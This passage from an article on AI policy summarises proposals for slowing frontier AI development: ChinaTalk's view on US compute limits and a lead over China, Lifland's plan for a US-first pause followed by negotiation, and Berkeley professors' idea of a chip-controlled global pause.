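An American law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might not shrink it at all. A pause of several years would shrink it more. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

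The Berkeley professors think a global pause could last for a decade or more if governments stopped the production of chips suitable for training. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, and these would gradually replace the old ones. Such a pause would depend much less on promises, because a developer without suitable chips could not train a frontier model. But many training chips already exist, and the professors accept that countries might not keep to the pause unless somebody counted those chips first.
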